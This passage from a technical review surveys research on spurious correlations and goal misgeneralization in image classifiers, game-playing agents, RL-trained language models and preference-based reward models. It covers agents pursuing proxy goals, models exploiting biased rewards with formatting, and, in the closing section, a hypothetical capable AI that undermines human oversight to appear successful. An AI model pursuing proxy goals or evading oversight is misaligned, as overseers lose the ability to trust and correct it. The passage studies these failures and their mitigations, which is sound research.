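| The dataset only, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on features from a network never trained on that dataset gave 88.7%, so training on Waterbirds added only about 4 points. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer reached 53.9%. The high scores on Waterbirds, including those on grey backgrounds, are therefore weak evidence that a network learns the core feature from data with a spurious correlation.

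CelebA provides better evidence. A network trained only on it rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, well above what ImageNet features alone achieved. The Dominoes and Colored MNIST networks had no pretraining either. Waterbirds is much smaller than CelebA and may have too few images for a network to learn good features from scratch.

Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced images alone gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about 4 points less than deep feature reweighting in both cases. Much of the success of deep feature reweighting on these datasets therefore comes from combining a good pretrained network with a few hundred balanced images. Izmailov and colleagues raised the results to 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by fine-tuning a stronger pretrained network, ConvNeXt, and retraining its last layer.

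### What changes inside the network

Qiu and colleagues examined individual neurons in networks they had trained on strings of +1s and −1s. The neurons formed two separate subnetworks, one with large weights on the inputs that make up the spurious feature and the other with large weights on the core inputs. When the correlation was strong, the spurious subnetwork persisted even after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer greatly reduced the weights on the spurious subnetwork relative to those on the core one.

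The researchers could not identify such neurons directly in image networks, so they fitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few neurons had large weights in both fits, which suggests that the two features are mostly separate in these networks too.

A simple model shows why balanced data has this effect. Suppose the core subnetwork contributes γ_c to the score for the correct label, while the spurious subnetwork adds γ_s on ordinary examples and subtracts it on counterexamples. With a share p of counterexamples, the average logistic loss is

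(1 − p) log(1 + e^(−(γ_c + γ_s))) + p log(1 + e^(−(γ_c − γ_s))).

When p is 5% and γ_c is 1, the loss is lowest when γ_s is about 2.2. This makes γ_c − γ_s negative, so the model misclassifies every counterexample. When p is 50%, the loss is lowest when γ_s is zero, whatever the value of γ_c, and the model classifies every counterexample correctly.

Longer training on the original data would also help, because the model gets counterexamples right once γ_c exceeds γ_s. But with 5% counterexamples, the best γ_s never falls below about 1.5, however large γ_c becomes. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining helps most early in training, when the network has only partly learned the core feature.

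### How balanced does the retraining set need to be?

Group labels can be expensive, so it would help if the retraining set did not have to be fully balanced. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) started with a balanced set and replaced some examples from the worst group or groups with others from the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group, so keeping 25% of the worst group meant using 23 blond men and 161 blond women. The first row is calculated from the relative gains they report.

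| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72% | 44% | 64% | 67% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

On CelebA, 23 blond men were enough for about three quarters of the total gain. Keeping 2.5% of the blond men, or about two, raised accuracy by 17 points. Most of this early gain must have a cause other than these two men, most likely class balance. Blond people make up 15% of the original training set but half of the retraining set, so the new last layer predicts "blond" more readily for everyone.

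On Waterbirds, retraining with 2.5% lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The set was so small that rounding left it with no counterexamples, and the new last layer relied on the background more than the old one had.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested class balance directly by retraining on held-out data balanced in different ways:

| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
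|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not balanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes, which needs no group labels, gave most of the benefit on CelebA and nearly all of it on CivilComments. It made no difference on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size. Waterbirds is a special case because each class in its validation set is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

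Retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the researchers just set aside 5% of the training data for it. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It hardly changed on Waterbirds and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI. Both parts of the data had the same group imbalance, so LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the gains, which they called a "free lunch".

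Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether neural collapse explains why last-layer retraining works. Neural collapse is the tendency of the features of all training examples in a class to converge on the class average. Because most examples in a class are ordinary, the average would mainly reflect them, and the last layer would be poorly suited to counterexamples. Held-out examples do not collapse, so retraining on them might lead to a maximum-margin boundary, which can be fairer to small groups.

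Neither part of this explanation matched the experimental results. Under neural collapse, the spread of features within classes would approach zero relative to the spread between classes. This did not happen on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

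Hill and colleagues instead attribute the gains to better group balance in the retraining set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the original training data. The retrained networks also performed similarly to a network trained from the start at the retraining ratio, especially on CivilComments. This suggests that the share of counterexamples in the retraining set matters more than the share in the original training data.

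The gain from retraining the last layer was largely due to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the baseline's classes by sampling the smaller class more often, which lowers worst-group accuracy when the whole model is trained on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining a single linear layer avoids this problem.

Another method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.9. Since the network does badly on counterexamples, they tend to get the largest weights.

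Group balance may not fully explain why retraining the last layer works, though. LaBonte and colleagues also adjusted the last layer using only the held-out examples on which the trained network and an earlier version of it disagreed most. On CelebA, this reached 83.9%, although only about 2% of the selected images showed blond men.

### Where retraining falls short

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) combined handwritten digits with photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. In training, one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. A network could therefore use the digit to tell an automobile from a truck and needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals.

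When Du mixed all the digits and photographs, the network labelled 99% of dogs shown with the cats' digit as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49%, although it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. About half of the gap remained, probably because the original training had not required finer distinctions, such as between cats and dogs.

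Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on how often ImageNet networks classify objects by texture instead of shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time when the two conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

Features can also mix core and spurious information. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), tested deep feature reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers digitally added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

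| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% in the group that was worst before retraining. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

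Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. But some of the neurons that kept their weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the last layer's weights cannot remove one of these responses and keep the other. Le and colleagues inferred what the neurons responded to from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a neuron, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

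The accuracy figures also suggest that the network still used the patches. After retraining, it classified both benign and malignant lesions much more accurately when they had a patch. The patches on benign lesions were real and those on malignant lesions were added by computer, so the retrained layer may have learned to tell real patches from added ones.

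## How large a share of disambiguating episodes do game-playing agents need?

In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so no episode distinguished getting the coin from running to that end. Researchers have also trained agents on mixtures of levels in which a known share separates the intended goal from the proxy goal, to find out how agents respond to such levels.

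### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin appeared in a random place. They tested every agent on levels where the coin's position was always random, and counted the episodes in which the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

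*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, lists the shares as 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%. The curve is therefore steepest between 0% and 2%, and these runs can't show whether 0.5% would have done nearly as well as 2%.

The coin had some influence even on the agent trained with 0% random coins, which missed it less often than an agent would miss an invisible coin. The bird likewise had some influence on the Waterbirds network trained without counterexamples. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

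The 2% overstates the amount of contrary evidence. Agents in this study trained on 100,000 levels, so about 2,000 would have had a randomly placed coin. Some of those coins must have been near the end of the level or on the ground in the agent's path, so an agent that only runs right would have collected them anyway.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites this result as showing that a 2% share "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. The original claim is weaker. Since larger shares helped further, some failures must have remained at 2%.

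### Which levels count as distinguishing

The same paper formally defines the levels that matter. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal, each written as a reward function. V^R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ under R, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes V^R̃(π; θ) also maximizes V^R(π; θ).
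- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes V^R̃(π; θ) falls more than C short of the highest possible V^R(π; θ).

With C = 0, every level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal in them loses a little reward. The disambiguating share α is the probability that a training level is C-distinguishing, provided the rest are non-distinguishing.

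The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently, because it is meant to identify levels where training can discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy goal, not the intended one. A level needs to allow only one bad policy to qualify, which is why the full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". A CoinRun level with the coin on the ground halfway along qualifies, since a player could jump over the coin and go on to the end. But an agent that runs straight through the coin gets the full reward on that level and learns nothing from it about what the designer wanted.

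### Three mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* then reports results for a much wider range of α, from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison. The agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The researchers built three versions of this task, adapted from earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
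|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, which takes one key each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture throughout training. It lasted 200 million steps in the first two environments and 400 million in the third. The researchers then measured the average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

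In the corner and keys environments, agents pursued the proxy goal until α reached about 10%. On the dish levels, an α of about 1% was enough to stop this. The agents with low returns could still play the game well. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

These thresholds are approximate. The sweep included no share between 10% and 100%, so the two higher thresholds are at the edge of what it covers. Walls also cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of the corner levels and 7% of those with the cheese anywhere, and the agent learns nothing about its goal from these levels. This hardly matters, because a nominal 10% share is about 11% among solvable levels.

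It is unclear why agents needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels with the dish than with the corner. One possibility is that an agent on the dish levels already has to learn to find an object wherever it is, and then only needs to switch to a different object. An agent that always goes to the same corner can ignore the cheese, so it has to learn to look for it from the distinguishing levels alone. Pretrained image networks have a similar advantage over networks that start from random weights.

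In the keys environment, the penalty for pursuing the proxy goal may be too small for the agent to learn much from it. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 20 steps late reduces its reward by only about 2%, unless the agent runs out of time. Making 10% of episodes disambiguating may therefore provide less corrective signal there than in the corner environment, where an agent that waits in the wrong place gets no reward.

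An average return can also hide a mixture of behaviours. For the corner environment, the researchers tested one trained agent per setting with the cheese in 122 different places, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. As α rose, the agent succeeded with the cheese in more of those places, though it still failed in some. An agent with an intermediate average return may therefore go for the cheese in one part of the maze and ignore it in another.

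### Training for longer

In several of the supervised experiments, longer training gave a network more chance to correct its reliance on a spurious feature. To test this on the dish levels, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs per setting. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, the extra training had diminishing returns and did not solve the problem.

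The paper calls this a slight improvement, but 0.1% is a tenth of the share that was enough after 200 million steps. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps include at least 1.56 million episodes. At a 1% share, roughly 15,600 or more of those episodes have distinguishing levels.

| α | Training steps | Distinguishing episodes, at least | Outcome on the dish levels |
|---|---|---|---|
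| 1% | 200 million | 15,600 | Agent goes for the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,560 | Agent often goes for the dish |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Agent has gradually stopped going for the dish |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Agent still often goes for the dish |

The two successful settings have similar numbers of distinguishing episodes, although their shares differ by a factor of ten. Slow correction predicts roughly this pattern. In the two-weight model, when counterexamples are rare, reducing their share to a tenth means the learner needs about ten times as much training. If the data are always new, it therefore needs about the same number of counterexamples in total. Memorization can't interfere much, because the agent keeps getting new mazes.

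This evidence comes from only one environment, with three runs per setting, and the comparison assumes that the agent learns much like a very simple model. The researchers did not extend ordinary training in the corner environment, where an agent at 1% would be the obvious candidate.

### Making the proxy goal easier to see

The 1% threshold on the dish levels also depends on how the agent sees the maze. Its observation is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese has one grid, while the dish has six identical ones because the researchers wanted to make it easier to learn.

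When a single grid showed the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Each extra copy of that grid made agents more likely to pursue the dish, even though six copies contain no more information about the two goals than one.

This agrees with Fazla and Hashemi's condition for classifiers, under which a stronger spurious feature keeps its early lead at larger shares of counterexamples. For agents too, the threshold probably depends on the pair of goals and how they are presented.

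### Moving the goal a short way or a long way

Two other experiments changed how far the goal could move instead of how often it moved. In one, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner of a maze, and made the region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

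By a strict count, α was high in most of these runs. If the region is a four-by-four square and every position is equally likely, the cheese is away from the corner square in 15 levels out of 16. Those levels are plenty of evidence against the proxy goal "go to the corner square", but almost none against "go to the upper right and look for cheese there", which works on every training level. α is always measured against one particular proxy goal, so an agent can still learn a different one when α is high. BERT similarly learned new shortcuts that fitted the HANS templates added to its training data.

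Shah and colleagues got a much better result from a similar change to CoinRun. They varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% collected them anywhere in the level. They set coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, which allowed three positions in that range. If these were equally likely, the coin was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

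The layout of the game may explain why nearby coins were enough. A CoinRun agent starts on the left and crosses the level to the right, so "run right until a coin appears, then get it" works wherever the coin is, whereas a mouse heading for the upper right corner of a maze may never pass the cheese. Shah and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, gave the network a memory, and drew on about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000.

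*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests the two kinds of dose together, using a fixed mixture of ordinary levels and levels with the cheese in a limited region near the corner. Ordinary training gave low returns whatever the size of the region. Training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return sometimes avoided the failure.

### Longer episodes

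Shah and colleagues varied only the episode length in the apples and monsters game, keeping the levels and goals the same. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it no longer needed them. They also trained one agent on 100-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes. These two behaved almost identically in 200-step tests, and once no monsters were left, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

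The relevant share here is the share of time that an agent spends without monsters. A 25-step episode contains hardly any such time, but in a 100-step episode, three quarters of the steps come after step 25, when the agent has often destroyed all the monsters. The experiment included no episode lengths between 25 and 100 steps, so the necessary share of monster-free time could be anywhere in a wide range.

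More training on short episodes would probably not have helped, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps and had stopped improving by then. The agent trained on short episodes still collected somewhat more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so it had not learned the proxy goal in its purest form.

### Agents beside classifiers

The next table compares the agents' thresholds with some of the supervised results from earlier sections. None of the agents was pretrained. "Contrary examples" means counterexamples or distinguishing levels, except for CoinRun, where it means levels with a randomly placed coin.

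| Task | Model | Share of contrary examples | Result at that share | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, pretrained | 5% of images | Worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, against 38.4% at 0% | 50 passes through 4,795 images |
| Colored MNIST, ten colours | Small network, random weights | 5% of images | 75.2% accuracy on counterexamples | 100 passes through 60,000 images |
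| Parities of +1s and −1s | Two-layer network, random weights | About 20% of strings | Below this share, learning takes much longer | New strings at every step |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | BERT, pretrained | 0.1% of pairs | 100% accuracy, against 19% with no added pairs | MNLI plus 405 pairs |
| MSGS, irregular verb or title case | RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 0.1% of sentences | Model follows the verb | Five passes through 10,000 sentences |
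| CoinRun | Convolutional network | 2% of levels | Agent misses far fewer coins | 200 million steps, 100,000 levels |
| Cheese in the corner | Convolutional network | About 10% of levels | Agent goes for the cheese | 200 million steps, new levels throughout |
| Cheese on a dish | Convolutional network | About 1% of levels | Agent goes for the cheese | 200 million steps, new levels throughout |
| Keys and chests | Convolutional network | About 10% of levels | Agent stops collecting too many keys | 400 million steps, new levels throughout |

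The corner and dish environments are the most comparable pair because they use the same algorithm, maze generator and training length, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Since thresholds vary this much between two small mazes, the difference between 5% for an image classifier and 10% for an agent is weak evidence that agents need a larger share of disambiguating examples.

CoinRun's 2% is hard to compare with the corner environment's 10%, even though the proxy goal in both is a location to reach. The 2% is a share that greatly improved the CoinRun agent, while the 10% is the share at which the failure roughly disappears in the corner environment. The CoinRun agent also learned with a step size ten times as large, which could help it correct an early preference for the proxy goal faster.

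The classifier most like the maze agents is the network that learned parities, which also started from random weights and kept getting new data. Like that network, the agents on the dish levels needed more time when contrary evidence was rarer, at least down to 0.1%.

The two text results are much less favourable than they look. Counterexamples made up 0.1% of all MNLI pairs, but 24% of the pairs with full word overlap. The 24% is the better figure to compare with an agent's α, because the spurious feature is present in every episode the agent sees: every maze has a corner, and every CoinRun level has a right-hand end. The 0.1% in MSGS can't be explained this way, but it depended on RoBERTa-base's extensive pretraining. A fair comparison with that result would need an agent that had learned a lot about coins, cheese or keys before its first rewarded episode.

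## Do the supervised findings hold when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Two studies of language models allow a closer comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning than the mazes and CoinRun do. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) varied the share of counterexamples in supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) adapted that design to reinforcement learning.

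### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues expected two quantities to predict which feature a model uses. The first is evidence, the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the core feature (the minority fraction p). The second is extractability, how easily a pretrained model can learn to detect a feature.

To measure extractability, they trained the model to detect one feature on a small block of examples, used it to predict the labels of the next block, added that block to the training data, and repeated this with larger and larger blocks. Each prediction adds −log₂ q bits to the feature's description length, where q is the probability the model gave the correct label. A 50% guess adds 1 bit, while a correct prediction made with 99% confidence adds about 0.01. The description length is therefore low if the model soon becomes accurate and confident.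 Relative extractability is the spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's, so a value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

The researchers fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. Training started from 2,000 sentences with both features or neither, and the share of counterexamples ranged from 0% to 50%.

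For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model classified test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, models used it even without counterexamples. This may be why RoBERTa needed fewer counterexamples after more pretraining, although Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown extractability causes the effect.

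*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also uses description length, and concludes that the feature a network prefers depends on the amount of training data. So the share of counterexamples isn't enough to predict what a network learns, even when combined with description length.

### Writing reviews for a reward

Cruz and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The model received a 16-token prompt and wrote 48 more tokens. A separate network then scored how positive the text was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt had the core feature, and negative text earned a high reward if the prompt lacked it.

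In one task, the core feature is a high rating at the start of the prompt and the spurious feature is the word "review". This gives four types of prompt:

| Prompt type | Example of an opening | Rewarded text | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 8/10 review: | Positive | (1 − p)/2 |
| Neither feature | 3/10: | Negative | (1 − p)/2 |
| Spurious-only | 3/10 review: | Negative | p |
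| Core-only | 8/10: | Positive | 0 (used only in tests) |

Each response is a complete episode, and a model that follows the word "review" loses reward on every spurious-only prompt. The minority fraction p therefore equals the disambiguating share α.

The table below shows four of the six tasks. The last column gives the share of counterexamples at which the model earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts.

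| Core feature | Spurious feature | Bits, core | Bits, spurious | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |

The other two tasks had a relative extractability above 1 and needed no counterexamples either. The tasks fall in the order that the supervised results predict, but extractability explains the size of the differences less well. The film task and the rating task have almost the same relative extractability, with a difference within the measurement error, yet the share of counterexamples they need differs by a factor of five.

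Without any counterexamples, reward on spurious-only and core-only prompts also rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns with the larger GPT-2-large, and in a second set of tasks that rewarded the model according to how toxic its text was. For GPT-2-large, they used the smaller model's description lengths in place of its own.

### Where the reinforcement learning results differ

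A model can get high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature without having learned the core feature. On prompts with only the core feature, reward rose with the share of counterexamples in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks the counterexamples did not teach the model to write positive text.

The training data permit this failure because both "write positive text if the core feature is present" and "write positive text if both features are present" earn full reward at every value of p. Only core-only prompts can separate the two rules, and training contains none. Jha and colleagues' supervised classifier had the same difficulty when the core feature was hard, so the failure also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Based on experiments with sequences of digits, Cruz and colleagues judge it to be worse in reinforcement learning.

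Training failed differently on the task with the even number of spaces, where reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply when the share of counterexamples was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text after every prompt, as if the core feature never occurred.

This policy can earn more reward than following the spurious feature. Suppose that text with the right sentiment earns 1 and text with the wrong sentiment earns 0. A model that follows the spurious feature earns 1 − p on average, while one that always writes negative text earns (1 + p)/2, which is more once p exceeds one third. At p = 50%, always writing negative text earns 0.75 against 0.5, without detecting anything in the prompt. The 50% in the table is therefore a share of counterexamples at which ignoring the prompt earns more than following the dash, not one that taught GPT-2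 to count spaces.

In the supervised experiments, GPT-2's error on sentences with both features stayed below about 0.6% at every share of counterexamples. But GPT-2 eventually learned all 20 of those feature pairs, whereas Cruz and colleagues designed the spaces task to make the core feature practically impossible to extract. They did not train a supervised classifier on their prompts, so the difference between the supervised and reinforcement learning results could be due to the harder feature as well as the training method.

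The experiments with digits are more alike, since both studies used the same four core features and the digit 2 as the spurious feature. When the core feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, Lovering and colleagues' classifier made no errors with 0.1% counterexamples. For the same feature, Cruz and colleagues report a reward above 0.9 out of 1 with 10% counterexamples. Reward on prompts with both features again dropped when the core feature was hard and counterexamples were common. The studies still used different networks and tasks, since Lovering and colleagues' network chose a label while Cruz and colleagues' wrote an increasing or decreasing sequence.

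Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had not converged. This filter would remove a run that always produced positive text but keep one that always produced negative text. The published averages therefore leave out some failures of reinforcement learning and include others.

Shuieh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, using larger models and the same data for both methods. In one task, some training questions had "no answer" as the correct response. When the share of these questions rose from 10% to 90%, average accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO. The smaller drop may be due to DPO changing the models less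 rather than making them more robust, because supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO, and used a learning rate almost seven times as high.

### Length and style in preference data

Chatbot developers seldom have a rule for deciding which response is right, so they often collect pairs of responses, ask people or another model which is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a kind of classifier trained by supervised learning, so it can pick up spurious features as other classifiers do. Length is a common example. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 50,000 comparisons by users of a chatbot website, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones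 160.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to create such a bias. They removed all responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added different numbers of pairs that were identical except for the formatting, always marking the formatted response as better. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased model would score the formatted response higher 50% of the time.

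| Added pairs, relative to the dataset | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The largest dose of bold text was no more than about 500 pairs. These pairs all support the spurious feature, with no counterexamples, so the experiment is more like the one with actors' names in film reviews than the one with Waterbirds. It shows how few consistent examples a rare feature needs to influence the model, but not how many counterexamples would remove that influence.

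Further training then strengthened the bias. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model using a biased reward model, PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new responses from the current model both led to more bold text and lists than training on a fixed set of scored responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise concludes that standard training turns subtle patterns in preference data into larger biases.

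Preference data is harder to balance than Waterbirds, because length is sometimes part of a response's quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing preference data by length lowers a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubles its failures on prompts where people want a longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, since the amount of information in a response also matters. A pair in which the shorter response wins is therefore a counterexample only if the responses are otherwise comparable.

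### Adding ties

Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues analysed ties in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026), using a simplified model of DPO. They treated training as logistic regression on the differences between two responses and assumed these differences were small enough for a linear approximation.

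They prove that training generally gives a spurious feature some weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a core feature. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this weight. The two effects can cancel, however, and under the same approximation the spurious weight would be zero if people's choices depended only on the core features and followed the standard logistic model. The result matters most when the spurious feature helps predict noisy choices, as colour does in the two-colour version of Colored MNIST.

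Ties penalize the spurious weight without affecting the core one directly, because the core features do not differ within a tie. Let r be the share of ties, λ the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and σ² the same quantity in ties. If these are equal in every spurious direction, ties reduce the size of the spurious weights to at most this fraction of what it was:

(1 − r)λ / ((1 − r)λ + rσ²)

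With σ² five times λ, 10% ties reduce it to at most 64% and 50% ties to at most 17%.

Moya and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to choose the better of two hotels. The core features included price, distance and rating, and the spurious ones included building age and lobby size. The test reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality. Accuracy rose from 64.1% with no ties to about 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%. As with many of the image classifiers, the first few percentage points of ties had the largest effect. The 5,000 ordinary pairs stayed in the training set, so the number of ties rose along with their share.

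The kind of tie also affected accuracy on the reversed test. In a separate comparison with 30% ties, accuracy was 86.7% when the spurious features strongly favoured a randomly chosen hotel and 76.9% when they favoured the slightly better one. It was 81.7% when only a tenth of the ties were of the first kind. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this by choosing the ties that should most reduce reliance on spurious features.

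Moya and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial data, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000. Accuracy when the correlation was reversed levelled off at about 25%, but it reached about 70% when ties replaced a quarter of the pairs. Enlarging an image dataset while keeping the share of counterexamples fixed usually helped, so the benefit of more data seems to depend on whether the core feature alone can explain the labels.

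### From prompts to goals

Cruz and colleagues' experiment tests which feature of a prompt GPT-2 uses to choose between two things it can already do. A fluent review with the wrong sentiment could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition. But the model reads one prompt and writes one response, with no changing environment to pursue an outcome in, so the task is closer to naming the bird in a photograph than to looking for a coin in a game.

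Length and formatting are properties of what the model produces, so a model that adds bold text to raise its score looks more like an agent with a proxy goal. But it does so because a biased reward model scores bold text higher, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct. The ordinary pairs in Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment are labeled correctly, but the task is again to choose between two described options.

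So far, the extension to goals is only an argument. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about their paper, Moya and colleagues treat "apparent success" as a possible spurious feature. During training, being helpful, harmless and honest is usually the best way to appear successful. A more capable system with more freedom might find actions, such as undermining human oversight, that appear successful without being any of these things. Training on ties between actions that are equally good but differ in apparent success could make the system rely less on apparent success.

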